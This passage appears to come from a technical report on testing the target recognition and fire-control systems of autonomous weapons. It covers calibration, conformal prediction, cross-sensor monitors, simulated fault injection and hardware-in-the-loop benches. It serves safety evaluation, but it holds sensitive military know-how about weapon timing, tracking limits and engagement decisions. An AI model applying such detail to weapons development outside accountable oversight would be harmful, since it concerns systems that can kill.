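| Above 0.95 (0.98) | 700 vehicles, 7 errors | 150 vehicles, 3 errors | 700 vehicles, 210 errors |
| 0.80 to 0.95 (0.88) | 200 vehicles, 23 errors | 250 vehicles, 37 errors | 200 vehicles, 70 errors |
| Below 0.80 (0.55) | 100 vehicles, 50 errors | 600 vehicles, 285 errors | 100 vehicles, 45 errors |

In clear weather, accepting every answer gives 80 errors, a risk of 8%. Abstaining when confidence is low reduces coverage to 70% of vehicles and risk to 1%. Fog raises the overall error rate to 32.5%, but it also lowers the recogniser's confidence, so coverage falls to 15% while risk rises only to 2%.

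The camera defect causes as many errors as the fog (325), so the two would look equally serious on a benchmark that reported only accuracy. But with the defect, the recogniser stays confident, still accepting 70% of vehicles and misclassifying 30% of them. The calibration error is 0.02 in fog and 0.24 with the defect. An operator who watched how often the system abstained would see no change from a clear day, and the system could not calculate its calibration error, because that requires the true labels. Any engagement threshold that uses this confidence as the probability that a target is hostile would be applied to the wrong value.

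Confidence scores can mislead even when no sensor has failed. The MoME paper reports a test that ran three separate decoders and kept the answer from the most confident one. This method had a mean average precision of 33.4 on clean data, against 70.3 for an ordinary single decoder. The paper attributes the drop to uncalibrated scores. The decoders were trained separately, so a score of 0.8 from one did not mean the same as 0.8 from another.

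Out-of-distribution detection measures how much an input differs from the training data and rejects the input if the difference is too large. It could catch the smoothed images even though the classifier is confident about them. The rejection threshold usually comes from examples of familiar and unfamiliar data. According to *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024), such a threshold becomes less accurate in radar target recognition as more new types of target appear, and eventually stops filtering them out.

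Abstention also cannot help when the detector reports no object. In the low-light tests on rescue drones, the detector missed the people, so there was no doubtful result to send to an operator. Vinaykumar and Kamasani call this failure silent because the output looks the same as it would for an empty field.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set includes the true one. It works with any classifier, including a badly calibrated one.

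Engineers run the classifier on labelled images that it did not train on. They score each image as 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the true class, so a high score means the classifier did badly. With 999 images and a target of 90%, they sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as a cutoff, q. For a new image, the prediction set contains every class whose probability is at least 1 − q.

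The guarantee holds because, if the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore falls within the first 900 places 90% of the time, and whenever it does, the set includes the true class. This requires the calibration and test data to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution.

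A cautious weapon could hold fire unless the set contained only "military". Suppose q is 0.8, so the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.2. If the classifier gives a civilian truck 0.60 for "military" and 0.40 for "civilian", the set contains both classes and the weapon holds fire. With the camera defect, the same truck might receive 0.90 for "military" and 0.10 for "civilian". The set then contains only "military", and the weapon may fire. The cutoff still comes from clean images, but scores from the damaged camera follow a different pattern. The counting argument fails because the new image is not a random draw from the same source as the clean images.

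*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports tests on ImageNet-C. Each trial set the cutoff with 1,000 clean photographs and tested it on corrupted versions of 49,000 others, aiming for prediction sets that contained the correct label 90% of the time. The standard method fell below that target and dropped further with each step in severity. Methods that allow for a set amount of change in the data did better, but they also declined as the corruption worsened, and allowing for more change makes the prediction sets larger. Larger sets mean more lost opportunities for a missile hunting a parked vehicle, and they can mean that a ship's gun with seconds to act fails to stop an incoming missile.

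Engineers can restore the guarantee by recalibrating on data from the new conditions. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), 1,000 labelled images from the new source were enough. A weapons programme could do this for conditions it can record in advance, such as desert dust or heavy rain, but not for a memory defect nobody has seen or a form of interference the enemy uses for the first time.

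Even without a fault, the guarantee applies only to the average over all cases, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that it need not hold for any particular subgroup. If 90% of vehicles are tanks and the rest are ambulances, sets that include the right answer for 95% of the tanks and 45% of the ambulances meet a 90% target exactly. The guarantee also does not limit errors among the cases the weapon acts on. If half of all sets contain a single class and all the errors fall among those, the error rate is 10% overall but 20% where the weapon might fire.

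### Monitors that compare modules

A network's confidence can stay high after a fault, so some engineers compare the outputs of different modules instead. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) built such a monitor for Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, and tested it in a simulator. Apollo detects obstacles separately by camera, lidar and radar, then merges the results into a fourth output. For each pair of outputs, the monitor checks whether the number of obstacles is the same where the fields of view overlap, whether matching obstacles are within 2.5 metres of each other, and whether they have the same type. With six pairs, this makes 18 tests.

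A failed test shows that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but not which one. The monitor links the tests to possible faults in a diagnostic graph, and an algorithm looks for the faults that best explain which tests passed and failed. If the camera disagrees with both radar and lidar while those two agree, the camera is most likely at fault.

The best algorithm classified individual outputs correctly 96.7% of the time. But most outputs are healthy at any moment, so a monitor can have high accuracy and still miss many faults. About 85% of the faults this algorithm reported were real, and it found about 67% of those present. On the simpler question of whether anything was wrong, a rule that raised an alarm whenever any test failed was right 89% of the time, more often than the more elaborate algorithm. A weapon that only needs to decide whether to hold fire might do best with the simple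 rule, if its users can tolerate the false alarms.

In another simulated drive, a deer crossed the road and the camera failed to detect it. The radar detected it, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision, when the car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. Then the deer left the radar's field of view. For several metres the camera and lidar both missed the deer and showed a clear road, so the monitor withdrew its alarm. The monitor detects errors by comparing modules, so it cannot detect an error that two modules share. Fog that blinds both a weapon's camera and its laser rangefinder could cause the same failure.

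Later work on learned fusion shows a similar limit. In MoME, a router chooses a decoder for each possible object. When the lidar data disappeared, the router sent 92% of objects to the camera-only decoder, and when the cameras disappeared, it sent all of them to the lidar-only decoder. In fog, it sent 99% to the decoder that uses both sensors, slightly more than on clean data. That may have been the right choice for accuracy, since MoME still scored 67.9 in fog, but it means the router's choices could not be used to detect fog. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that fusion can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it, so a separate diagnostic system is necessary.

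A method by Jin and colleagues diagnoses faults in cameras and lidar by treating the radar as a fault-free reference. That may be reasonable on a road, but an enemy can jam a radar, so designers of a weapon's monitor should not assume that any one sensor is accurate.

### From recognition accuracy to a weapon's behaviour

Testers learn more from poor recognition results than from good ones. A detector that finds nobody at dusk cannot support a weapon that relies on it alone at dusk, however good the rest of the weapon is. High accuracy does not show how the weapon will behave, because the decision to fire depends on how errors are distributed over time and across types of object.

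Suppose a weapon fires only if its recogniser labels a vehicle "tank" in at least eight of ten successive images, and the recogniser mislabels tractors as tanks in 10% of images. If the errors are independent from image to image, the chance that a given tractor is mislabelled in at least eight of ten images is about one in 2.7 million. But the same 10% could arise because the recogniser mislabels one tractor in ten in every image, in which case the weapon would fire at one tractor in ten. Benchmarks that score images one at a time cannot distinguish these cases. Ice on a lens or a stuck camera setting affects every image in a sequence, so the resulting errors are closer to the second case. Testers need to run corrupted video through the tracker and count errors per vehicle.

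Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally. Confusing two models of enemy tank lowers the score but may not change the decision to fire, while mistaking an ambulance for a troop carrier could kill the people inside. A useful test report would give the rate of each confusion under each fault, particularly for civilian objects the weapon is likely to encounter. The public military datasets contain few civilian objects. The Army's infrared collection has two civilian vehicles, and the ten types in MSTAR are all military.

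The effect of a missed detection depends on how the targeting rule uses the detector's output. If a ship's gun fails to detect a missile, it does not fire at it. But if a loitering munition may attack a tank only when its software finds no people nearby, failing to detect them permits the attack. Darkness that hides people from the detector then removes a safeguard, and the munition is allowed to attack by default, which its designers may never have intended. The designers could treat "no people found" as unknown whenever the image is darker than the lowest brightness at which the detector still finds people in tests. Average brightness is easy to measure, and the check would not depend on the network that had failed.

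## Fault injection in simulation

In fault injection, engineers simulate the whole targeting system and deliberately introduce a fault to see whether bad data lead to a bad shot. Recognition benchmarks measure only how well a system identifies objects, while these simulations also test how it tracks them and decides whether to fire. The simulations endanger nobody, and testers can repeat the same engagement thousands of times with small changes.

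### From fault to verdict

Suppose a gun with a radar protects an airfield against attack drones. The tester chooses a fault and its location, severity, onset and duration. For example, the link between the radar and the tracker might lose every detection or one in five, for half a second or ten seconds, starting when the drone is three kilometres away or about to strike.

Where the fault is injected determines how much of the system the test covers. Corrupting the raw radar signal tests every later stage, but the quality of the result depends on how realistic the simulated corruption is. Editing the tracker's output, for example by deleting a drone from its list of objects, is simpler and works with any sensor. But it bypasses detection and tracking, so the tester has to guess which errors those stages would make.

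The tester then runs the engagement with the fault and without it. Both runs use the same random numbers for wind, receiver noise and the drone's manoeuvres, so any difference comes from the fault. The fault-free run also reveals failures that occur without the fault. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested OpenPilot, software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car under a driver's supervision. With no faults injected, OpenPilot had accidents in 12 of 120 simulated highway runs, ten of them in the one situation where the car ahead braked suddenly to a stop.

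Finally, the tester classifies the outcome by a rule written before the campaign. For the airfield gun, the rule could be:

| Outcome | What happens in the run with the fault |
|---|---|
| Masked | The gun makes the same correct decisions as without the fault |
| Detected and handled | The gun reports the fault, holds fire until it has identified the drone again, and still stops it |
| Missed engagement | The drone gets through, whether or not the gun detected the fault |
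| Unintended engagement | The gun fires at a friendly drone or at anything else its operators did not mean to attack |

If the gun shoots at a friendly drone while the hostile one flies past, the run contains both kinds of failure and should count under both. Luck may also hide the effect of a fault. If the hostile drone happens to fly straight while the radar is silent, the tracker's prediction stays correct, so testers need to vary the drone's path before they conclude that the gun tolerates the fault.

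### Eight ways for sensor data to go wrong

In November 2026, Possenti and colleagues published a taxonomy of faults in cameras, radar and lidar. It sorts the faults by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. For a tracker, how a fault changes the data matters more than its origin, and the taxonomy's entries include eight such changes.

| Change in the data | Example | Effect on a tracker |
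|---|---|---|
| Dropout | A sensor's driver software crashes and stops sending | It must predict without measurements |
| Frozen output | A lidar's electronics fail and its last scan repeats | Moving objects seem to stop |
| Bias | A lidar adds a constant error to every distance | Objects appear too near or too far |
| Drift | Heat gradually changes a radar's calibration | The error grows slowly |
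| Noise | An ageing lidar detector reports points where there is nothing | Tracks jitter and false objects appear |
| Delay | A radar's processor falls behind and sends old target lists | Objects appear where they used to be |
| Loss of synchronisation | Bad timestamps put a camera and a radar out of step | One object can look like two |
| Misalignment | Vibration turns one sensor relative to another | Objects shift sideways, most at long range |

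If a radar points one degree away from its recorded direction, it will place a drone two kilometres away about 35 metres to one side of its true position, an error that can matter a great deal to a weapon. Each measurement still looks plausible, so checking that sensor alone may not reveal the fault. Possenti and colleagues recommend comparing sensors with one another to catch calibration faults, and checking timestamps and the order of frames to catch software faults.

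An open-source toolkit adds faults to recorded driving data. It has 94 routines: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Faults with a graded effect come in four severities, from mild to extreme. Users schedule faults in bursts of consecutive frames and can make some, such as the ageing of a radar amplifier, worsen during the run. The toolkit labels every frame with the active fault, its severity and the random seed, so another laboratory can recreate the faults and measure how many a monitor detects and how quickly.

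A routine's name does not reliably indicate what it tests. "Silent failure" repeats the last good image for a camera but produces an empty frame for lidar and radar, so a check for empty data would catch the lidar and radar failures but miss the camera failure. Severity names can also mislead. An "extreme" delay is eight frames for every sensor, which is 0.8 seconds for a camera at ten frames a second but two seconds for a radar at four.

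Possenti and colleagues have not calibrated the severity levels against damaged sensors, and they advise users to read the results as evidence of sensitivity, not as safety figures. If a tracker fails under "severe" drift, its designers know that drift is a weak point, but not how often it will cause a failure in service.

Recorded data also stay the same whatever the software decides. A drone in a recording will not turn away when a gun opens fire. To study a whole engagement, testers need a closed-loop simulation, where each decision changes what the sensors pick up next.

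### A two-second radar dropout

Suppose the hostile drone flies towards the airfield at 50 metres a second, and the gun's radar goes silent for two seconds when the drone is 500 metres away. The tracker coasts on the drone's last measured velocity:

predicted position = last position + last velocity × t

where t is the time since the last detection. After two seconds, the predicted drone is 100 metres closer. The real one may be somewhere else because the last position and velocity were slightly wrong, or because the drone has turned or changed speed. If these errors are independent, the typical size of the position error in any one direction (its standard deviation, σ) is

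σ(t) = √[σ_p² + (σ_v × t)² + (½ × σ_a × t²)²]

Here σ_p and σ_v are the uncertainties in the last position and velocity, and σ_a is the typical size of an unknown acceleration. With invented values of 2 metres, 2 metres a second and 10 metres a second squared, the uncertainty grows as follows:

| Time since last detection | σ | Three times σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.0 m | 6 m |
| 0.5 s | 2.6 m | 8 m |
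| 1.0 s | 5.7 m | 17 m |
| 1.5 s | 11.8 m | 35 m |
| 2.0 s | 20.5 m | 61 m |

The unknown acceleration soon becomes the main source of uncertainty because its effect grows with the square of time. The uncertainty barely changes in the first half second, then increases eightfold over the next 1.5 seconds.

Suppose the gun's rounds are effective only while σ is at most 5 metres. The track reaches that limit about 0.92 seconds after the last detection. The rounds take about half a second to cover 500 metres, and the drone can keep turning while they fly, so the gun has to stop firing about 0.42 seconds into the dropout. If the software checked the uncertainty at the moment of firing instead of at impact, it would allow shots for another half second, and the last would arrive with an uncertainty of about 11 metres.

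The track's identity has a separate time limit. When the radar recovers, the tracker searches around the drone's predicted position and accepts a detection within, say, three standard deviations. After a 1.6-second outage, that search area is wide enough to include a friendly drone on a parallel course 40 metres to one side of the predicted position. After two seconds, the tracker may match the friendly drone's echo to the old track, which is still labelled "hostile", and the gun may fire at the friendly drone. If the outage lasts 1.6 seconds or longer, the system should discard the label and identify whatever it finds afresh when the radar recovers.

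Both limits depend on an accurate estimate of σ. Suppose the designers tuned the tracker for drones that fly almost straight and set σ_a to 1. After two seconds it calculates an uncertainty of 4.9 metres, so a check on the current track would let the gun fire throughout the dropout. But a drone that turned at 10 metres per second squared would be 20 metres from its predicted position by then. The tracker's output would give no sign of this. Fault injection reveals it because the simulator provides the drone's true position, so testers can compare the actual error with the uncertainty the tracker calculated.

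A full campaign might combine five dropout lengths, ten onsets, straight and turning drones, and engagements with and without the friendly drone. With 50 random variations of each of these 200 combinations, the campaign would need 10,000 pairs of runs. The result of an otherwise identical fault can depend on when it starts. In the example, the drone is still 400 metres and eight seconds away when the radar returns, so holding fire has little downside. If the dropout starts at 150 metres, the drone is one second away when the radar returns, and a gun that waits to identify it again will probably miss it. Testers should report both kinds of failure for each onset, since an average over all ten would hide the results for dropouts in the last few seconds.

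### Injected faults in driving software

Most published fault-injection campaigns in simulation concern driving. Two early tools, AVFI and Kayotee, simulated sensor failures and disturbed the inputs of neural networks to test how a car's decisions changed. AVFI, from 2018, could also inject faults into the networks themselves and into other hardware and software. Such tools established the method, but many are hard to reuse on another vehicle because they depend on a particular sensor or driving program.

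In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) altered the information that a simulated car's perception software passes to its control software. They call the resulting errors hallucinations. The car had to cross a one-way street through gaps between five vehicles with right of way. They ran the simulation 8,695 times without injected errors and 9,661 times with them. Without injected errors, there was about one run with a collision for every 100 without. With injected errors, there were roughly three for every 100.

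| Injected error | Odds of collision relative to no injection |
|---|---|
| A real vehicle is missing | 5.2 |
| Part of the view is blank | 4.9 |
| The whole scene is turned by a fixed angle | 2.5 |
| A vehicle appears that does not exist | 2.2 |
| Information arrives late | 1.8 |
| Distances are wrong by a fixed proportion | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

Within these groups, small changes to an error made a large difference to the odds of a collision. Turning the scene 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by about seven, but none of the turns to the left had a significant effect. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, while one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. When the missing or imaginary vehicle was the third in the line of traffic, collisions were rarer than with no injected error. A tester who tried only one direction, delay or vehicle could have reached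 very different conclusions about the car depending on which they chose.

A car can also avoid collisions by never crossing. Some runs could end with the car waiting indefinitely, but Nascimento and colleagues analyse only collisions and distances and leave unsuccessful crossings to future work. If a weapon test also left out failures to act, a fault that made the gun hold fire would look like an improvement.

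The distance results are less trustworthy than the collision results. With injection, the average closest distance between the car and another vehicle fell from 8.62 to 7.02 metres. In half the conditions, the software randomly determined once, at the start of each run, whether the error would occur, with a probability of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%, so about 18% of those runs should have contained an error. Yet the average closest distance across all those runs was 1.73 metres below the 8.62-metre baseline. If the runs without an error behaved like the baseline, the runs with one would need a negative average distance, which is impossible.

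The two sets of runs probably differed in something other than the injected errors, perhaps the timing of the simulation when the injection software was active. The collision results seem more reliable, because the odds of a collision stayed near or below the baseline at the two lowest error probabilities and rose to 8.5 times the baseline at 50%. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how often the injected error actually occurred.

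Chen and colleagues used fault injection to compare safeguards. They gave OpenPilot a false distance to the car ahead, a false road curvature, or both. The sizes of the errors came from earlier experiments with adversarial patches, which are patterns on a car or a road that mislead a neural network. Without safeguards, every run ended in an accident. The table gives the share of accidents that each arrangement of safeguards prevented, from about 120 runs for each type of fault.

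| Safeguard | False distance | False curvature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake that shares the false data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency brake with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and command check | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, command check and brake with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

The first column is direct evidence for giving a monitor its own data source. The same emergency brake prevented every accident when it had a separate sensor and fewer than one in five when it did not. But an independent sensor helps only if it measures the quantity that has gone wrong. When the fault was a false curvature, the separate sensor made almost no difference, because the car was steering out of its lane and the brake depends on the distance to the car ahead.

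Safeguards can also interfere with each other. With both faults present at once, the simulated driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, while the driver combined with an emergency brake and a command check prevented 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the emergency brake, which overrode the driver. Their figures give at least as much reason to blame the command check, which blocks acceleration and braking beyond set limits. Adding the check alone cut the driver's success from 69% to 38%, and then adding the brake raised it to 52%. The cause may be uncertain, but testing each safeguard separately would not have revealed the drop.

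Chen and colleagues also tried a neural network as a backup. It received correct sensor data throughout and took over when its commands differed too much from OpenPilot's. When the injected fault was a false distance, the backup prevented nearly all the forward collisions, but in 66% of runs the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it. The backup would have looked successful if the campaign had counted only forward collisions, the accident that the fault was meant to cause.

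In these tests, Chen and colleagues simulated the driver with fixed rules and a reaction time of 2.5 seconds. The driver prevented 78% of the accidents that followed a false curvature when they shortened the reaction time to one second, and 40% when they lengthened it to 3.5 seconds.

### Searching for rare failures

Random injection wastes most of its runs, since most faults do no harm at most moments. A brief error in a car's speed control is far more dangerous just behind a braking truck than on an empty road. Guided search uses a model or the results of earlier runs to choose where to inject next.

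Jha and colleagues (2019), in *ML-Based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, built DriveFI, a tool that selects which faults to inject. It uses a Bayesian network, which represents how the probability of one variable depends on others, to model how errors pass through the driving software. For a given moment, the network estimates what the car would have done if one value, such as the throttle command, had been wrong. If the car would have needed more distance to stop than it had before hitting something, DriveFI selects that fault for a full simulation. The estimates are much quicker than the simulations, so the tool can assess far more faults than it injects.

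Jha and colleagues tested DriveFI on driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu. They report that it found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, while several weeks of random injection found none. This is strong evidence that random injection can miss dangerous faults, but it does not show that the software was likely to fail on the road.

Suppose a campaign can choose among a million combinations of fault and moment, and 50 of them lead to a wrong shot. A random campaign of 5,000 runs has a 78% chance of missing all 50. A guided search might pick 500 promising combinations and find 40 of them. Then 8% of the guided runs fail, although only one combination in 20,000 is dangerous. The failure rate in service is a separate figure that depends on how often each combination occurs.

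Statisticians can correct for the selection by giving less weight to fault combinations that the search sampled more often than they occur in service. They need to know the search's probability of selecting each combination, which must be above zero for every dangerous one. They also need an operational profile with the frequency of each fault, but nobody has these frequencies for interference that an enemy has not yet tried.

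The number of failures can also mislead because hundreds of them may be variations of one situation with one cause, and a single correction may remove them all. Designers learn more from counting distinct causes and from searching again after the correction, since the first search may have kept returning to the failures that were easiest to find.

A search for weapon faults also needs a measure of how close each run came to failure. For unintended engagements, this could be the smallest distance between the gun's rounds and a friendly aircraft. For missed engagements, it could be the time left when the gun stopped the threat. A search that used only the first measure could miss every fault that makes the gun too cautious.

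### Whether the results carry over to weapons

Vehicle results are relevant because cars and weapons process sensor data in similar steps, so the eight data changes can affect both. The way the parts were connected caused the emergency brake to fail when it shared false data, and a weapon with the same connection would have the same flaw. Outsiders can also check vehicle studies more easily because they can run OpenPilot and the toolkit themselves.

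The percentages are much less useful. The emergency brake scored 100% because stopping took the car out of danger, but a gun that stops firing still has a drone coming towards it. The driving studies also simplify what they test. Nascimento and colleagues used a single junction and a deliberately simple control program, and they restrict their risk figures to that setting.

A real opponent would also be harder to counter than the simulated ones. Chen and colleagues modelled a deliberate attack, but the false distance followed the same pattern in every run, whatever the safeguards did. An enemy who learned that the brake had its own sensor would try to deceive that sensor as well. Testers can use a search algorithm to simulate an enemy who responds to each new safeguard, but the algorithm can use only the kinds of interference that somebody has programmed, so the tests will not cover new forms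 of jamming.

Weapon testers outside the military also lack public data for choosing realistic scenarios. Chen and colleagues took their six driving situations from a US government list of common events before crashes, and Nascimento and colleagues used national crash reports to justify choosing a junction. No comparable public record shows how often a friendly drone flies close to a hostile one, or how long a radar usually stays silent under attack. Without that information, an outsider can show that a fault is dangerous in a chosen engagement but cannot show that the engagement is typical.

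Vehicle results are therefore more useful for suggesting weapon tests than for replacing them. The emergency brake result, for example, is a good reason to test whether a gun's monitor approves a shot when the monitor and the tracker receive the same false data. Passing that test in simulation would still leave doubts about the simulation itself. Engineers can address some of these by running the real components under the same faults.

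### Combining fault injection with formal proof

A formal proof covers every sequence of events but only the faults in its model, while a simulator tests only one run at a time. *Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems* (Farooqui and Sangchoolie, 2023) proposes using the two methods together throughout development.

Engineers could start by adding faults to the mathematical model as events that may happen at any time. For the earlier firing interlock, which permits a shot only while the camera's picture counter advances, these faults might include a counter that keeps running when the picture freezes and a memory error that changes "invalid" to "valid". The model checker then searches for any sequence that ends in a shot on bad data. If it finds one, the testers know which fault to inject in the simulator and when. If it finds none, the interlock in the model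 tolerates all the listed faults, whenever they occur.

Each added fault makes the search harder, because a fault that can be present or absent may double the number of states. With ten such faults, an interlock with a million states could have about a billion. Engineers can therefore search the states of a small part of a weapon more easily than those of a whole targeting system.

If, in simulation, the interlock responds to an injected fault in a way the model does not allow, the model is wrong, and so is any proof based on it. Simulation can also estimate figures that a proof has to assume, such as the share of frozen images that a monitor flags.

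Farooqui and Sangchoolie propose this as a research direction and offer no experiments showing that it finds more dangerous faults than guided search. The method also cannot prove that a recognition network labels objects correctly. Engineers could model the network as a part that may return any label at any time, and check whether the rest of the weapon still prevents an unsafe shot. If the weapon relies on the network alone to tell a tank from a tractor, the model checker would quickly find a sequence in which the weapon fires at the tractor. The designers would then have to add an independent check or show by other means that the network seldom makes that mistake.

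## Hardware-in-the-loop tests

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect real parts of a weapon, such as its seeker or fire-control computer, to a simulation of everything else. The real parts receive the signals they would get in an engagement, and their responses determine what the simulation sends them next. Using real parts can reveal faults that nobody thought to program into a simulated version.

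### How the bench works

A test bench for an infrared-guided missile repeats four steps:

1. A scene computer calculates what the seeker should see from the missile's current position.
2. A projector turns that picture into infrared light, often with a grid of tiny resistors that each glow like one point of the scene.
3. The real seeker detects the light, and the real processor issues a steering command.
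4. A flight computer calculates how the missile would respond, turns the table that holds the seeker, and sends the new position to the scene computer.

At 100 cycles a second, all four steps must finish within 10 milliseconds. The bench cannot stop its clock to let a slow calculation finish, as an ordinary simulation can, because the real seeker keeps running.

*Hardware-in-the-loop test facility for the standard missile-3 kinetic warhead* (Patchan, 2005) describes a bench of this type for a ship-launched missile interceptor. The bench has one computer for the warhead's motion, another for the scenes, a resistor-array projector and supporting optics. Some parts of a weapon are usually simulated. For example, engineers can't safely fire a missile's thrusters beside a projector, so they model the thrusters in software.

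A radar bench has a signal generator in place of the projector. It returns a copy of each radar pulse after a delay that sets the target's apparent distance. Engineers can also bypass the sensor and send images straight to the processor. Sedlar (1989), in *IRDIS*, describes an infrared system for this at Eglin Air Force Base. Direct injection gives engineers exact control of the image, but it cannot reveal a fault in the lens or detector.

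Hardware-in-the-loop tests are easy to confuse with software-in-the-loop tests and captive-carry flights. A software-in-the-loop test runs the weapon's program on an ordinary computer with no weapon hardware. In a captive-carry flight, an aircraft carries the real seeker past real targets without launching the missile.

| Test | Real | Simulated or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | The weapon's program | Sensors, weapon computer, flight and surroundings |
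| Hardware-in-the-loop | Selected parts, running in real time | Flight, surroundings and all other parts |
| Captive carry | Seeker, targets, terrain and weather | Launch, missile speed and steering by the seeker |

Programmes often move from one type of test to the next. Prasad, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling and simulation of IIR seeker for an aerospace vehicle*, first modelled an infrared seeker on a real-time computer with the data connections used by real equipment. They then tested the seeker's performance with machines that simulate the motion of the vehicle and its targets.

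### Timing, heat, wiring and power

Suppose the radar of the airfield gun sends data to the fire-control computer every 50 milliseconds. The computer takes 20 milliseconds to process each batch, plus half a millisecond for each object it is tracking. With ten objects, it finishes in 25 milliseconds. If false echoes from rain raise that number to 80, each batch takes 60 milliseconds, so the computer falls another 10 milliseconds behind with each one. After three seconds, it is processing data about half a second old. Unless the software corrects for the delay, it will place a drone flying at 50 metres a second about 25 metres from its true position.

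In this case, the rain makes the data late. A simulation that stops its clock during each calculation would miss this delay, and a tester who injected rain and late data as separate faults would miss it too.

Heat can cause the same overrun more gradually. Many processors slow down when they get hot, so a computer that keeps up for ten minutes may fall behind after an hour in the sun. Testers will find this only if they run the bench long enough and at a realistic temperature.

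Wiring also introduces faults. Many military aircraft and weapons send messages between components over a shared data bus called MIL-STD-1553B. It adds a check bit to every 16 bits of data, which lets the receiver reject many garbled messages. If the software replaces a rejected message with the last valid value, a loose connector can produce a frozen reading.

A power interruption can cause several faults at once. The weapon that watches a road through a camera on a mast has an age check, which subtracts each image's time stamp from the computer's clock time and blocks the shot if the result is more than half a second. If the power dips for 80 milliseconds and the computer restarts with its clock at zero, the camera's clock, which runs on its own battery, still reads about 7,200 seconds. The check then calculates an age of about minus 7,200 seconds for a new image. Because this is less than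 half a second, the check accepts the image, and it would also accept one several seconds old.

If the same dip also delays the video link's images by two seconds, the weapon can fire at a position the vehicle has left. A software simulation that resets every clock together would not reveal the problem. Once someone discovers that negative ages occur, the repair is simple, because the check can reject them too.

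### Recording the effect on the release decision

Testers inject such faults with equipment between the real parts. A switch box can open one wire in a cable, a device on the data bus can hold back a message, and a programmable power supply can lower the voltage for an exact time. The release signal goes to a recorder instead of a gun or warhead. All the records share one clock, so that testers can trace a wrong shot back to its cause. For the weapon on the mast, the record might be:

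| Time since the power dip | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Supply voltage drops for 80 milliseconds |
| 4.0 s | Computer finishes restarting with its clock at zero |
| 4.2 s | Age check accepts an image that is two seconds old |
| 5.0 s | Release signal turns on |

The release signal alone would not show whether the age check had worked. If the signal stayed off, the tracker might instead have lost the vehicle during the restart, which would give no assurance about the next run. In *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) argue that testers need to measure an autonomous system's internal states to find out whether a problem lies in its perception, its reasoning or its choice of action. On a real-time bench, however, extra logging software takes up processor time, so it can create an overrun or change the timing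 enough to hide one.

The exact moment of a fault also matters. Suppose the computer is vulnerable for only one millisecond in each 50-millisecond cycle, while it copies a new track into memory. Fifty runs with the fault at random moments have about a 36% chance of missing that millisecond, whereas moving the fault forward one millisecond per run covers the whole cycle in fifty runs.

Bench runs are slow because they happen in real time. The earlier campaign of 10,000 pairs of runs would take nearly 28 days of continuous operation if each run lasted two minutes. Testers therefore tend to search for dangerous cases in software first, then run the most important ones on the bench.

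Haugh and colleagues describe the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which supports this approach. It runs autonomous software in a virtual environment and searches for conditions in which the software performs badly or is very sensitive to its inputs. Testers use the results to choose physical tests, then use the physical test results to correct the simulation.

### Missile-defence benches

Missile defence has the best public record of hardware-in-the-loop testing, partly because real firings are so expensive. *HWIL*, an article from SPIE, the international optics society, says that cost and complexity limit interceptors to a few real flights. It dates one of the main US facilities, the Kinetic Kill Vehicle Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulator at Eglin, to 1986. A kinetic kill vehicle destroys a missile by colliding with it.

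The US Missile Defense Agency also tests whole networks of weapons. Its Missile Defense System links radars, satellites, command computers and several types of interceptor. *Missile Defense*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), says that each element in a ground test is represented by either a digital model or its actual hardware and software. Simulators then feed all the elements the same simulated attack.

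The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reviews these tests independently. The missile-defence chapter of its fiscal year 2025 annual report, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, lists five hardware-in-the-loop ground tests. Most examined new radar or command functions, or how the system's elements worked together in a particular region. One repeated part of an earlier test after the agency had made changes in response to the findings. The public list omits the number of simulated engagements and any failure rates, and DOT&E gives further detail only in a classified report.

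The tests also provide little evidence about degraded inputs. DOT&E reports that flight tests, ground tests and detailed simulations have all represented only a limited range of decoys, debris, attack sizes and electronic attack, which includes jamming.

A hardware-in-the-loop test is inadequate if its simulation is unreliable. In November 2023 the US Army ran a three-day simulated air battle with hardware in the loop to assess LTAMDS, its new air-defence radar. The test used models that had not been accredited, or officially approved, for that purpose. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, from the fiscal 2024 report, judged the assessment inadequate because it was unclear whether the results represented reality. Army units with the same radar destroyed their targets in three live firings between that month and March 2024. These firings showed that the radar could work in three particular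 engagements, but they could not replace a reliable simulation of a large air battle.

### Whether anyone has checked the simulations

Models need verification and validation just as weapons do. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2018) explains that validating a model means determining how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use. The last step is official accreditation for a specific purpose.

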